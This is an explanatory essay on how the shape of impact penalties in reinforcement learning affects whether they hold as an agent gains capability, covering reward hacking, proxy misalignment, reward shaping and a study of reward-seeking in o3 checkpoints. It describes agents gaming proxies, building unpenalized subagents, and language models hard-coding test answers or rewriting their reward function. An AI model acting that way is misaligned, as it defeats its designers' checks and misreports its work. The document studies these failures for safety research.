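# How the shape of a penalty on an AI system decides whether it holds as capability grows

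## What a penalty measures and what added capability means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward. Designers write the reward by hand or fit it to human judgements, and training pushes the agent towards the behaviour that earns the most reward. Rewards are easy to get wrong because they cover only the task and leave out nearly everything else in the environment that people would rather keep as it is. A common fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows when the agent breaks things, gathers power or drifts from behaviour its designers already trust.

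A penalty that works on a weak system may fail on a strong one. The weak system hardly needs a penalty. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network, which falls over and does neither good nor much harm. Systems become dangerous as they become competent. In the paper's model, a very capable agent knows its environment and picks, out of everything it could do, whatever scores highest on the proxy reward. The proxy reward is the one that training optimizes, as distinct from the true reward, which is what the designer wants. The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant uses the phrase "robustness to scaling up" to mean that a proposal keeps working, or at least fails gracefully, as the system becomes more capable. Whether a penalty has this property depends largely on its mathematical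 form.

### A robot, a room and a vase

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that must get from one point to another as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. If the agent is a robot on a tiled floor, the straight path from its starting tile to the door might take four steps and go through the vase, while the path around the vase takes six.

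The *state* is a full description of the room at one moment, giving the robot's tile and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is a step to a neighbouring tile, or standing still. A *policy* is the robot's rule for acting, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a probability distribution over actions given the state, so it covers every possible state, including ones the robot never reaches. The *reward* is 1 on reaching the door and 0 on every other step. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less.

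With γ = 0.9 and no discount on the first step, the straight line is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 and the detour 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590. Under the best policy, the agent walks through the vase, because saving two steps adds 0.139 and the reward does not depend on the vase.

Now subtract a penalty:

penalized reward = reward − λ × penalty

The penalty weight λ (β in some papers) is the reward subtracted for each unit of penalty. If breaking the vase incurs a single unit of penalty on the second step, the straight line is worth 0.729 − 0.9λ, and the detour is worth more when λ exceeds about 0.154.

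A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty of this kind. Krakovna and colleagues intend this, because an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and a flat ban on irreversible change would rule out the omelette however much the designer wanted one. But a large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase. If the door were worth 100 instead of 1, the two saved steps would be worth 13.9, and a penalty weight of 0.154 would not deter the agent from breaking the vase.

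λ is therefore hard to set. The usual practice is to start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) treat the formula above as the general form of most proposals, and warn that a single reduction can take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. Too high a λ can stop the agent from doing its task. In the small simulated worlds of *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), finishing the task incurs a penalty of exactly 1, so the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ, and no agent with λ above 1 ever finishes.

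### Excess ability and the four shapes

We have not yet defined "one unit of penalty". A large family of penalties measures change in what the agent *could achieve*. Counting physical changes instead would not work, because almost any action rearranges a vast number of atoms. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) points out that most of those changes matter to nobody.

Choose some goals and number them k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Write Vₖ(s) for the agent's ability to achieve goal k from state s, and choose a baseline state b for comparison. The excess ability for goal k is

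xₖ = Vₖ(s) − Vₖ(b)

and the penalty is a weighted sum over the goals:

D = Σₖ wₖ · f(xₖ)

Here wₖ is the weight of goal k, and the summary function f turns excess ability into a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this the value-difference form. It includes relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, the two main penalties in the literature on side effects. A positive x always means that the agent can do more than it could from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, as do Lindner and colleagues, so anyone comparing their formulas with this one has to flip the sign of x.

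Suppose the goal is to deliver vases to a shelf, and ability is the number of vases the robot could deliver. At the baseline, there are two vases in the room. If the robot breaks one, x is −1, and if it breaks both, x is −2. If it instead opens a locked cupboard with one or two more vases inside, x is 1 or 2.

| Shape | f(x) | x = −2 | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
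| Loss-only | max(−x, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain-only | max(x, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Symmetric | absolute value of x | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Loss-only, capped at 1 | min(max(−x, 0), 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Symmetric, capped at 1 | min(absolute value of x, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A loss-only penalty applies only below the baseline, and a gain-only penalty applies only above it. The symmetric penalty is the sum of the two at every value of x, so its halves can be studied separately. A capped penalty cannot exceed a fixed maximum, however large the harm, and any of the other shapes can be capped. Some penalties have a cap that is implicit in their definition. Unreachability, a simple penalty, is 1 minus the agent's ability to get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum of 1 with the first irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking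 one.

The penalty applies f to each goal before summing, so gains on one goal cannot offset losses on another. Suppose the robot breaks the only vase in the room, and its chance of delivering the vase falls from 1 to 0. It then picks up a trolley, which raises its chance of moving a heavy crate from 0.2 to 0.7. If each goal has a weight of one half, the loss-only penalty is 0.5, the gain-only penalty is 0.25 and the symmetric penalty is 0.75. Averaging the two changes without applying f would give −0.25, because the gain from the trolley would cancel half the loss from the vase.

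### Capability inside the measurement

Ability is a maximum. If vₖ(s, π) is how well policy π does at goal k from state s, then

Vₖ(s) = max over all policies π of vₖ(s, π)

The penalty depends on how well the robot could carry a vase if it tried its best, even if it never does. Capability therefore affects both the agent's search for a good policy and the quantity that the penalty measures.

In the single-vase example with a loss-only penalty, a robot without a gripper cannot deliver the vase whether it is whole or broken, so V is 0 in both states, x is 0, and breaking the vase incurs no penalty. If the robot has a gripper, it can deliver the whole vase but not the broken one, so the same accident gives x = 0 − 1 = −1 and a penalty of 1. If it also has glue and can mend the vase nine times in ten, it could deliver the broken vase with probability 0.9. Then x = 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and the penalty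 drops to 0.1, even if the robot leaves the pieces on the floor. Adding policies can never lower Vₖ in any one state, because Vₖ is a maximum over the available policies. But x is the difference between two such maxima, and either may rise more than the other, so added capability can raise or lower the penalty.

In practice, agents have to estimate these maxima, which ties the penalty to capability again. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, agents began by treating every state as unreachable from every other and revised this as they moved around, so an agent that had explored little had few known abilities to lose. Turner and colleagues also divide the penalty by the agent's total ability under inaction, so that the choice of units doesn't matter. As a side effect, the penalty for losing one unit of ability shrinks as the total grows, from λ/10 when the total is 10 to λ/100 when it is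 100.

### Three baselines

A penalty with a *starting-state* baseline compares the current state with the one the agent started in. It counts every change since then, including changes the agent didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands.

Under *inaction throughout*, b is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. This baseline doesn't penalise the agent for the clock running, but a robot told to save a vase from the rubbish may collect its reward and then throw the vase away, because that returns the world to the baseline.

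*Inaction for the last step only*, usually called stepwise inaction, sets b to the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The penalty then counts each change once, when the agent makes it, but can miss delayed effects unless the designer also compares simulated futures.

The choice of baseline changes how strongly a given λ affects the robot's behavior. In the vase room, the last-step baseline gives one unit of penalty, on step two. Under either of the other two baselines, the vase still counts as broken on steps three and four, so the discounted penalties total 2.439 by the time the robot reaches the door. A weight of 0.057 is then already enough to make the robot go around the vase.

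Doing nothing is not always a safe baseline either. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, where doing nothing means a crash. The choice of baseline is also separate from the choice of shape. Turner and colleagues combine the last-step baseline with a symmetric penalty, while *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines it with a penalty on negative effects only.

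### Three kinds of added capability

An agent can become more capable by searching better among the same options, by gaining new options, or by having other agents act alongside it. A penalty that holds under one of these changes may fail under another.

Real upgrades tend to mix more search with new options. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) varied model size, training steps, the precision of actions and the noise in observations. Extra training steps are close to pure search. Finer actions add options. In a traffic simulation, the experimenters rounded each action to the nearest multiple of a step size, and a smaller step size allows actions that a larger one excludes. Cleaner observations also add options, because a policy can respond only to differences the agent can detect. A bigger network probably does some of both, since it can represent policies that a smaller one cannot.

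To determine when a penalty holds as capability grows, we fix the goals, their weights, f, the baseline and λ, and change only the capability. *Harm* means the behaviour the designer wanted to discourage, judged by what happens in the world and not by the size of the penalty.

Under **more search**, the penalty *holds* if the policy found by the stronger search does no more harm than the one found by the weaker search. It *tightens* if the new policy does less harm and *loosens* if it does more. Both can happen in the vase room. Take the loss-only penalty with the last-step baseline and λ = 0.5. A crude search limited to the straight line and standing still picks the line, which scores 0.729 − 0.45 = 0.279. A better search finds the detour, which scores 0.590 and leaves the vase intact, so the penalty has tightened.

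Suppose, though, that a conveyor belt runs past the vase, and a still better search finds a four-step plan in which the robot slides the vase onto the belt on its way through. For one step the robot could still snatch the vase back, so its ability is intact and there is no penalty. On the next step the robot walks on, but standing still would also have lost the vase, so the difference from the baseline is again zero. The vase smashes, the total penalty is zero, and the plan is worth the full 0.729. Better search has now loosened the penalty, although the robot's options never changed.

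A penalty that tightens as capability grows can become too strict. Lindner and colleagues expect this where small disturbances grow into large ones, as in weather. An agent that predicts consequences in fine detail would find that nearly every action leads far from the baseline, and a penalty on that distance would push it towards doing nothing.

New options can change the smallest penalty at which an agent can do a given amount of harm. The penalty holds if they never lower that minimum. It tightens if they raise the minimum for some amount of harm and lower it for none, and it loosens if they lower it for any amount. In a room without the belt, the gripper tightened the loss-only penalty by raising the minimum for breaking the vase from 0 to 1. The glue loosened it by lowering that minimum to 0.1. At λ = 0.5, the straight line is then worth 0.729 − 0.045 = 0.684, more than the detour, so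 the robot goes through the vase again.

**More agents.** The comparison is between the agent's actual penalty, which depends on its own abilities, and a joint penalty, which the same formula would give if Vₖ were a maximum over the policies of all the agents acting together. The penalty holds if the actual penalty is at least as large as the joint one in every state. It tightens if it holds and the actual penalty is strictly larger in some state, and it loosens if the actual penalty is smaller in any state. Suppose the robot has a gain-only penalty and builds a subagent, a second machine whose abilities the formula does not measure directly. The robot alone could deliver one vase before, and it can still deliver only one. The new machine could deliver ten, but for now it stands idle whatever the robot does. The robot's own excess ability is 0, so its penalty is 0. Together the two machines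 could deliver eleven vases, an excess of 10, so the penalty loosens.

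## What a stronger optimizer guarantees and what it does not

Suppose an agent picks from a list the option a with the highest penalized score, R(a) − λP(a), where R(a) is the option's reward and P(a) is its penalty. Adding options to the list never lowers the best available score, but it can raise or lower the penalty of the option the agent picks. Raising λ never raises that penalty if the list stays the same, but a λ high enough to keep the penalty low on one list may not keep it low on a longer one.

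### Scores, weights and penalties

Adding options cannot lower the best score, because the old best option is still on the list. More search over the same list also cannot lower the best score found, as long as the search keeps the best option so far.

This assumes that the old options keep their old scores, which may not hold when the penalty measures ability. In the vase room, with the loss-only penalty, the last-step baseline and λ = 0.5, adding a gripper gives the robot more options but lowers its best score from 0.729 (walking through the vase) to 0.590 (taking the detour).

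The claim about λ takes a few lines to prove. Keep the list fixed, let a be a best option at weight λ, and let b be a best option at a higher weight μ. Each is best at its own weight, so

R(a) − λP(a) ≥ R(b) − λP(b)

R(b) − μP(b) ≥ R(a) − μP(a)

Adding the two inequalities cancels the rewards and leaves

(μ − λ)(P(a) − P(b)) ≥ 0

Since μ is larger than λ, P(b) cannot exceed P(a). The proof does not depend on how P is computed, so it covers loss-only, symmetric and capped penalties. However, the result is guaranteed only if the agent finds the best option. If the agent may fall short of the best score by up to ε each time, the same addition gives only P(b) ≤ P(a) + 2ε/(μ − λ), so a small increase in λ could come with a large increase in penalty.

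Now λ stays fixed at 1 while the list of options grows. At first the agent can do nothing or take a mild option with reward 3 and penalty 1. The mild option scores 2, so the agent takes it. An upgrade might then add either of the last two options below.

| Option | Reward | Penalty | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmful | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
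| Clean | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The incurred penalty rises from 1 to 5 if the upgrade adds only the harmful option, and falls from 1 to 0 if it adds only the clean option. The best score goes up in both cases, so we can't tell from a rising score whether the penalty rose or fell.

A fixed weight therefore lets the agent trade more harm for more reward. At λ = 1, the agent accepts four more units of penalty for anything over four more units of reward, and the harmful option offers seven. A limit, such as a ban on any option with a penalty above 2, would exclude the harmful option whatever its reward. With a fixed weight, the chosen option must still score at least as well as doing nothing, so its penalty can't exceed its reward divided by λ, but this ceiling rises with the reward on offer. Doubling λ sends the agent back to the mild option until another upgrade makes available an option with a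 reward of 30 and a penalty of 10.

This matters when a designer starts with a high λ and lowers it until the agent becomes useful. Alex Turner's *Attainable Utility Preservation: Scaling to Superhuman* (2020) gives a condition for doing so safely. The penalty for any catastrophic plan should be, for example, at least ten times the penalty for the most impactful plan the designer would accept. Suppose the acceptable plan has reward 1 and penalty 1, and the catastrophic plan has reward 5 and penalty 10. The acceptable plan beats inaction once λ falls below 1, but the catastrophic plan does so only below 0.5, so the designer sees useful behaviour first and stops lowering λ.

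The factor of ten protects the designer only while the catastrophic plan's reward is less than ten times that of the acceptable plan. If the catastrophic plan had a reward of 20, it would beat inaction as soon as the designer lowered λ below 2, before the agent had done anything useful. A λ tuned on today's options may also be unsafe when the agent gains new ones. If the designer stops at 0.9 and an upgrade later adds that catastrophic plan, the plan scores 11 and the agent takes it.

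### When a better score means a better outcome

So far the penalty has stood in for harm, but the reward and the penalty are both written by the designer and together make up the proxy reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising a proxy could ever lower the true reward. Write J₁(π) for the expected total proxy reward of policy π and J₂(π) for its expected total true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

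J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*. The definition covers any process that moves towards higher proxy scores, even if the agent never finds the best policy, or even a good one.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot can only choose whether or not to clean each room, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone outscores cleaning the other two rooms. Small changes in the true values matter too. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each room as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic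 and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen (2 versus 1) but is worth less (2.5 versus 3).

The main theorem concerns policies that can randomize. Call a reward *trivial* if every policy earns the same amount of it, and call two rewards *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order. In any finite environment, if the set of policies contains an open set (roughly, a policy together with every small change to its action probabilities), then two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable only if they are equivalent. This condition on the set holds for the set of all policies, the set of all policies within some margin of the best, and the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

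The theorem holds because a policy's total reward is linear in its visit counts, the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Each reward function therefore has one direction in the space of visit counts along which total reward rises fastest. If the directions for the two rewards differ, a small step from any policy in an open set can raise one reward and lower the other without leaving the set.

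Suppose that, for the options in the table, P measures harm perfectly, but the designer's true reward is R − 3P and the proxy is R − 2P. The true rewards for doing nothing, the mild option and the harmful option are 0, 0 and −5, and the proxy scores are 0, 1 and 0. The proxy and the true reward don't rank any two of these options in opposite orders. But if the agent can randomize, it can take the mild option one time in ten and the harmful option otherwise. This lottery has a higher proxy score than doing nothing (0.1 versus 0) but a lower true reward (−4.5 versus 0). Once lotteries are allowed, any weight other than 3 makes the proxy hackable, even though P measures harm without error.

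Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies, there is always a non-trivial unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward. The deterministic policies in a finite environment form such a set. A proxy that is unhackable on one set of policies is also unhackable on any subset, but adding policies can make it hackable, as the lottery shows.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a policy with a low proxy score and a high true reward as evidence of hackability, even though training on the proxy is unlikely to find such a policy (their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes). A hackable proxy may also never lead to hacking. The theorem shows that some change in policy almost always raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but not how likely training is to make that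 change or how much true reward would be lost.

### Losses without a floor

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when the loss is certain and how large it can get. In their model, the designer cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another. The proxy covers only some of the attributes, and each attribute has a minimum value.

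One of their examples is a content recommender. The designer cares about the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Limited resources mean the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As it shifts resources towards the proxy, it reaches a point where all four attributes are at 5 and the total is 20. If it continues until diversity and well-being hit a floor of zero, revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the total is 14.1. The true value rises and then falls below where it started, while the proxy rises throughout.

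Whether the loss has any limit depends on two conditions. The first is that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The second is that some attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough minimum. If the first condition holds, then for any u, a low enough minimum guarantees that fully optimizing the proxy leaves utility at or below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the first condition fails, the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy.

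A factory with two attributes, output x and air quality y, illustrates both conditions. Each attribute is measured from its starting level, and each extra unit of output requires giving up one unit of air quality, so x + y ≤ 0. The true utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, which starts at −2 and gives each attribute diminishing returns. If the proxy is output alone, utility falls to about −3.1 after one extra unit of output, −20 after three and −148 after five. A floor of −3 on air quality would stop the fall at about −20, but without a floor utility falls without limit. If the true utility were x + y instead, the factory could keep trading air quality for output without lowering utility. The set of good feasible states would then be unbounded, so the first condition would fail.

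Suppose the designer adds a loss-only penalty on air quality. Giving up one unit of air quality yields one unit of output and incurs a penalty of λ, so any λ above 1 keeps the factory where it is. Then a better machine gets three units of output from each unit of air quality. At λ = 1.5, each unit given up yields a net gain of 1.5, and the agent runs air quality down to its floor. The penalty measured the right thing, but it stopped working because the upgrade raised the output from each unit of air quality while λ stayed fixed.

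Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the problem disappears if the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute exactly at its starting value, because every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a true gain. This supports the idea behind penalties on side effects, but holding an attribute fixed is a limit rather than a penalty, and the robot must protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Their other remedy, letting a person keep replacing the proxy as circumstances change, works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the person's updates.

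A small error in the proxy can also cause a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a terminal goal worth a large reward M, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. To reach the terminal goal, it passes through an instrumental goal, a state that matters only because it leads to the terminal one. If the proxy is correct everywhere except that it gives a reward of M/20 at the instrumental goal, the policy with the best average proxy reward stays there forever and never reaches the terminal goal.

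### How much a designer would have to specify

A designer might avoid these losses by writing a better proxy. Marklund and colleagues give a lower bound on the information a proxy must contain to be safe with the fully informed maximizer in their model. They measure it as the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, which is the number of bits the proxy reveals about what the designer wants.

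Their toy case, which contains most of the argument, has an infinite list of possible outcomes, each safe with a small probability p, independently of the others. A safe outcome has a true reward of 1 and an unsafe one 0. The outcomes are divided at random into N piles, only one of which is attainable in the real environment. The agent, unlike the designer, knows which pile this is, and it brings about the outcome in that pile with the highest proxy reward.

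To be safe with probability v, the proxy must put a safe outcome at the top of an average pile with probability v. A proxy that knows nothing of the designer's wishes would succeed with probability p. Raising the chance from p to v takes, for each pile, at least

d(v, p) = v log₂(v/p) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − p))

bits. The piles are independent, so the bits add up and the total is at least N × d(v, p). If one outcome in a thousand is safe, the designer wants safety half the time, and there are a million piles, then d is about 4 bits and the total is about 4 million.

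The general theorem replaces v with a safety threshold, p with a number slightly above the average true reward from optimizing an arbitrary goal, and N with 1 divided by the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face.

Four million bits is only half a megabyte, so the bound is not prohibitive by itself. It becomes prohibitive if safe outcomes are far rarer or far harder to attain. Marklund and colleagues consider a coding agent whose outcomes are complete records of future prompts, data and logs, and suggest that one such record might take terabytes to specify and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. But the bound counts the bits needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, not to write one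 out in full. Picking one out would take a terabyte only if safe outcomes were as rare as one in 2 to the power of eight trillion. They could be that rare among all conceivable records, nearly all of which are noise, but real environments don't produce records at random.

The bound depends heavily on independence assumptions. The theorem treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one broken vase is bad gives no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes into cells that share one reward, and argue that the bound stays large because a cell is no more attainable than a single outcome in it. That holds if the outcomes in a cell are all attainable or all unattainable together. But if each is attainable independently with probability one in a million, a cell of ten million outcomes almost always contains one the agent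 can reach. The million-fold factor then drops to about 1, and the bound falls from 4 million bits to about 4.

The theorem also assumes that what the agent can bring about is independent of what the designer values. This is also disputable, because people have filled their surroundings with things they want to keep, and many outcomes a household robot can bring about leave those things undisturbed.

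The bound also assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy doesn't depend on the environment. A penalty on lost abilities breaks this assumption because it compares what the agent could achieve in the actual environment from two different states, so the bound as it stands doesn't cover it. The bound does cover a penalty that is a fixed function of the outcome, but such a penalty helps only to the extent that it carries information about the true reward.

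In this theorem, capability means complete knowledge and complete search. If the agent gains new options and everything else stays fixed, the attainability of each outcome can only rise, so the lower bound can only weaken. If every outcome were attainable, the designer would need to identify just one safe outcome.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can improve an agent's performance. The agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that do best without any information about the environment or the reward. It then maximizes the proxy reward minus a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far its new distribution over policies has moved from the starting one. For any positive amount of information, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a penalty weight at which the agent does better than it did at the start. This requires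 only that some of the starting policies sometimes do better than others.

The proof assumes a proxy equal to a small fraction η of the true reward plus independent noise. When optimization begins, true performance rises at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies, so the first small step improves true performance on average. For two policies worth 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.01, and with η = 0.1 the initial rate is 0.001. The theorem doesn't show how large the total gain could be or when to stop optimizing, and it relies on the proxy's errors being unrelated to the true reward.

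### Whether the system maximizes its reward

Much of this assumes a system that picks whatever scores highest. Turner disputes that assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which deals mainly with policy-gradient training, a method that makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Turner argues that reward shapes the network's tendencies without becoming its goal. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens whatever computation led the robot to do that. If the robot later learns about the button, it has no particular reason to seize it, because nothing so far has strengthened a tendency to pursue it.

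Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that pursue reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Turner advises asking what habits the training builds instead of looking for objectives that are safe to maximize. Turner later called the 2020 post's treatment of reward functions as goals a misconception, in a note added to that post on penalties.

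Turner returned to the question in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*. By then language models often found unintended ways to pass their tests, such as writing the expected answers into the code. Turner classes this as gaming the specification, which differs from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model nudged towards rewriting its own reward function did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner withdraws the 2022 argument that a system early in training would not know about reward and so could not come to seek it, because language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than the 2022 arguments suggested, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

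The line between the two behaviours is blurry. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the post argues that models like OpenAI's o3 seem to pursue a version of the task that is closer to what the grader checks than to what the user meant.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They made two copies of each of several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3 without safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which graders reward a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy was trained on the same documents with the preferences swapped. If a model follows what it was taught about the grader's preference, the two copies should write different code. The gap in the grader's favour tended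 to grow from early to late checkpoints, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In a test where a model had to promise not to use a tool it needed, the late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more than the early checkpoint's on what it had been taught the grader rewarded.

This falls short of the reward-seeker in Turner's prediction, which would reliably choose reward over finishing the task and would try to influence the reward signal. But it shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its beliefs about reward, so the premise may be partly true and become more so as training continues. A penalty would affect such a model's behavior only where the model believes the penalty will be applied.

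Without the premise, the inequalities still hold for the best option, but a trained model may be far from it. Raising λ could then leave the penalty unchanged or increase it. The argument about net reward still applies to training. If a model happens to try the harmful option at λ = 1, the net reward of 5 reinforces that choice more strongly than a net reward of 2 would reinforce the mild option. Training does not reinforce an option the model never tries.

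The results of Skalse and colleagues apply almost unchanged to a system that does not explicitly optimize its proxy, since they compare policies by their scores and assume nothing about goals. The unlimited losses in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model don't carry over automatically, because they require the proxy to reach its maximum or grow without bound. The information bound doesn't carry over automatically either, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a model whose parameters are frozen before deployment is not explicitly optimizing anything. Their result on limited optimization requires only that a policy has shifted part of the way towards higher proxy reward. Some systems maximize by construction, whatever goals the model inside them has learned. For example, a program that samples many answers and returns the one with the highest reward-model score maximizes that score over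 those samples.

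## Shaping rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Designers also add terms to a reward to help an agent learn, a practice called reward shaping. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a long time before it has anything to learn from, so the designer adds small rewards for progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* which terms a designer can add without changing the best policy. Their theorem matters for penalties too, because a penalty that leaves the best policy unchanged cannot restrain an agent that finds that policy.

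### Paying for progress without charging for retreat

Suppose a robot moves clockwise round a ring of four tiles, A, B, C and D. From D it can either step off the ring to the goal, for a reward of 100, or continue to A. Every step except the one to the goal has a reward of −1. (The numbers come from a similar example in Toryn Klassen's 2016 slides on the paper, which have the same title.) To help the robot find the goal, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards it, but no penalty for going from D back to A.

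| Step | Task reward | One-sided bonus | Two-sided term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| B to C | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| C to D | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| D to A | −1 | 0 | −9 |
| Whole lap | −4 | 9 | 0 |

Without the bonus, each lap loses 4, so the robot does best by going straight to the goal for a total of 97. With the one-sided bonus, each lap earns 5. Going straight to the goal now earns a total of 106, but doing one lap first raises that to 111, and doing ten raises it to 156. If the robot doesn't discount later rewards, it never has a reason to leave the ring.

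Heavy discounting can keep the fault from changing which behaviour is best. At γ = 0.9, going straight to the goal is worth 78.3 and circling forever only 13.6. At γ = 0.99, where later rewards count for more, going straight to the goal is worth 103.0 and circling 126.1, so the robot does better by circling and never reaching the goal.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). In their first experiments, they rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. In the passage that Klassen quotes, they remark that their reward function "actually rewarded" such behaviour. On each circle, the agent gained reward while approaching the goal and lost none while moving away.

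### Why the terms cancel

The two-sided term in the table charges 9 for the step from D to A, which is exactly what the robot earned by getting from A to D. In general, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds to the reward for each step

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

In the ring, states A, B, C and D have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal has a potential of 0. The theorem is that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any potential and any environment.

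To see why, take any path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. With discounting, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes it away. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the path ends in a terminal state with potential zero, the first part is zero. If the path never ends, the first part shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way, the path's total falls by Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's expected total from s₀ falls by the same amount, so the policies keep their order. The argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment.

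As Klassen notes, this kind of shaping shifts every policy's score by the same amount, so a policy that scores 2 below the best before shaping still scores 2 below it afterwards. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, the shaped and unshaped rewards are equivalent, so the added term creates no new way to hack the reward.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), which applies the theorem to agents built on language models, gives two conditions for the theorem to hold. The discount inside F must match the one the agent applies to its rewards, and the terminal potential must be zero. The ring shows why the discounts must match. At γ = 0.9, plain differences of 3, 3, 3 and −9 have a discounted sum of about 1.57 per lap, because the positive terms come before the negative one and are discounted less. With γ included in F, the four terms become 2.7, 2.4, 2.1 and −9, and their discounted sum is exactly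 0.

A good potential makes the task easier to learn. Suppose the designer knew the best total obtainable from each tile, which without discounting is 97, 98, 99 and 100 for A to D, and used those totals as potentials. Every correct step would then earn exactly 0, and going from D back to A would earn −1 + 97 − 100 = −4, so the robot would only have to look one step ahead to choose correctly. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning by an arbitrarily large amount, because the theorem guarantees only that the optimal policies stay the same, not that the agent finds them quickly.

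### The sense in which this form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved that for any term without this form, there is some environment and task reward for which adding the term makes a suboptimal policy optimal. In undiscounted tasks, the condition means that the added terms must sum to zero around every loop, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024).

The same condition applies to any two routes between the same two states. Suppose the added terms total 2 more on the first route than on the second. In an environment where the second route earns 1 more in task reward, the agent should take the second, but the shaped reward is 1 higher on the first. This can't happen with a potential-based term, because its total depends only on where the route starts and ends.

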